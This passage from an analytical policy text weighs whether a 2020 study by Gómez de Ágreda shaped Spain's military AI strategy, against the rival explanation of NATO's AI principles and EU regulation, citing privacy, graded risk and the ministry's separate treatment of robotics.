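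The rival explanation is that NATO and the European Union would have led Spain to the same policy without the study. The documentary evidence for NATO's role is good. Spain describes its principles as aligned with the alliance's 2021 AI strategy, which NATO revised in 2024. Ministry staff also work with NATO's Data and AI Review Board and have circulated its advice on good practice in Spain, including a toolkit for turning the alliance's principles into practical assessments. The only trace of the study in the same period is an academic citation.

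EU law influenced Spanish officers less directly, by giving them a model even where it did not bind them. Pareja Pérez noted that many of the new AI rules do not apply to military uses, but he still borrowed the draft regulation's idea of graded risk. The conference in Granada also treated the regulation as Europe's future framework for AI.

Spain's alignment with NATO does not prove that Spanish officials copied NATO's list of principles, since governments that agree on principles within an alliance may already have held them. The study preceded NATO's AI strategy by two years, so it cannot have taken its ideas from there, and its authors could have influenced colleagues who later worked on Spanish or allied policy. NATO's list also does not explain Spain's choice to host the REAIM summit or its privacy principle, which came from elsewhere.

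The ministry's inclusion of privacy is weak evidence of influence by the study's lead author, Gómez de Ágreda. Privacy was one of the six principles he identified in 2020, but he found it in most of the ethical codes he compared, and European data protection law gave the ministry a more obvious reason to include it. The other principles on his list are no more distinctive.

The ministry also departed from the study's grouping of artificial intelligence, automation and robotics. It wrote a strategy for AI alone and arranged its research on ground robots through a separate agreement with the CDTI. This may simply reflect how the ministry divides its work, but the grouping is the most recognisable feature of the study that is known for certain, and it is absent from the strategy's title.
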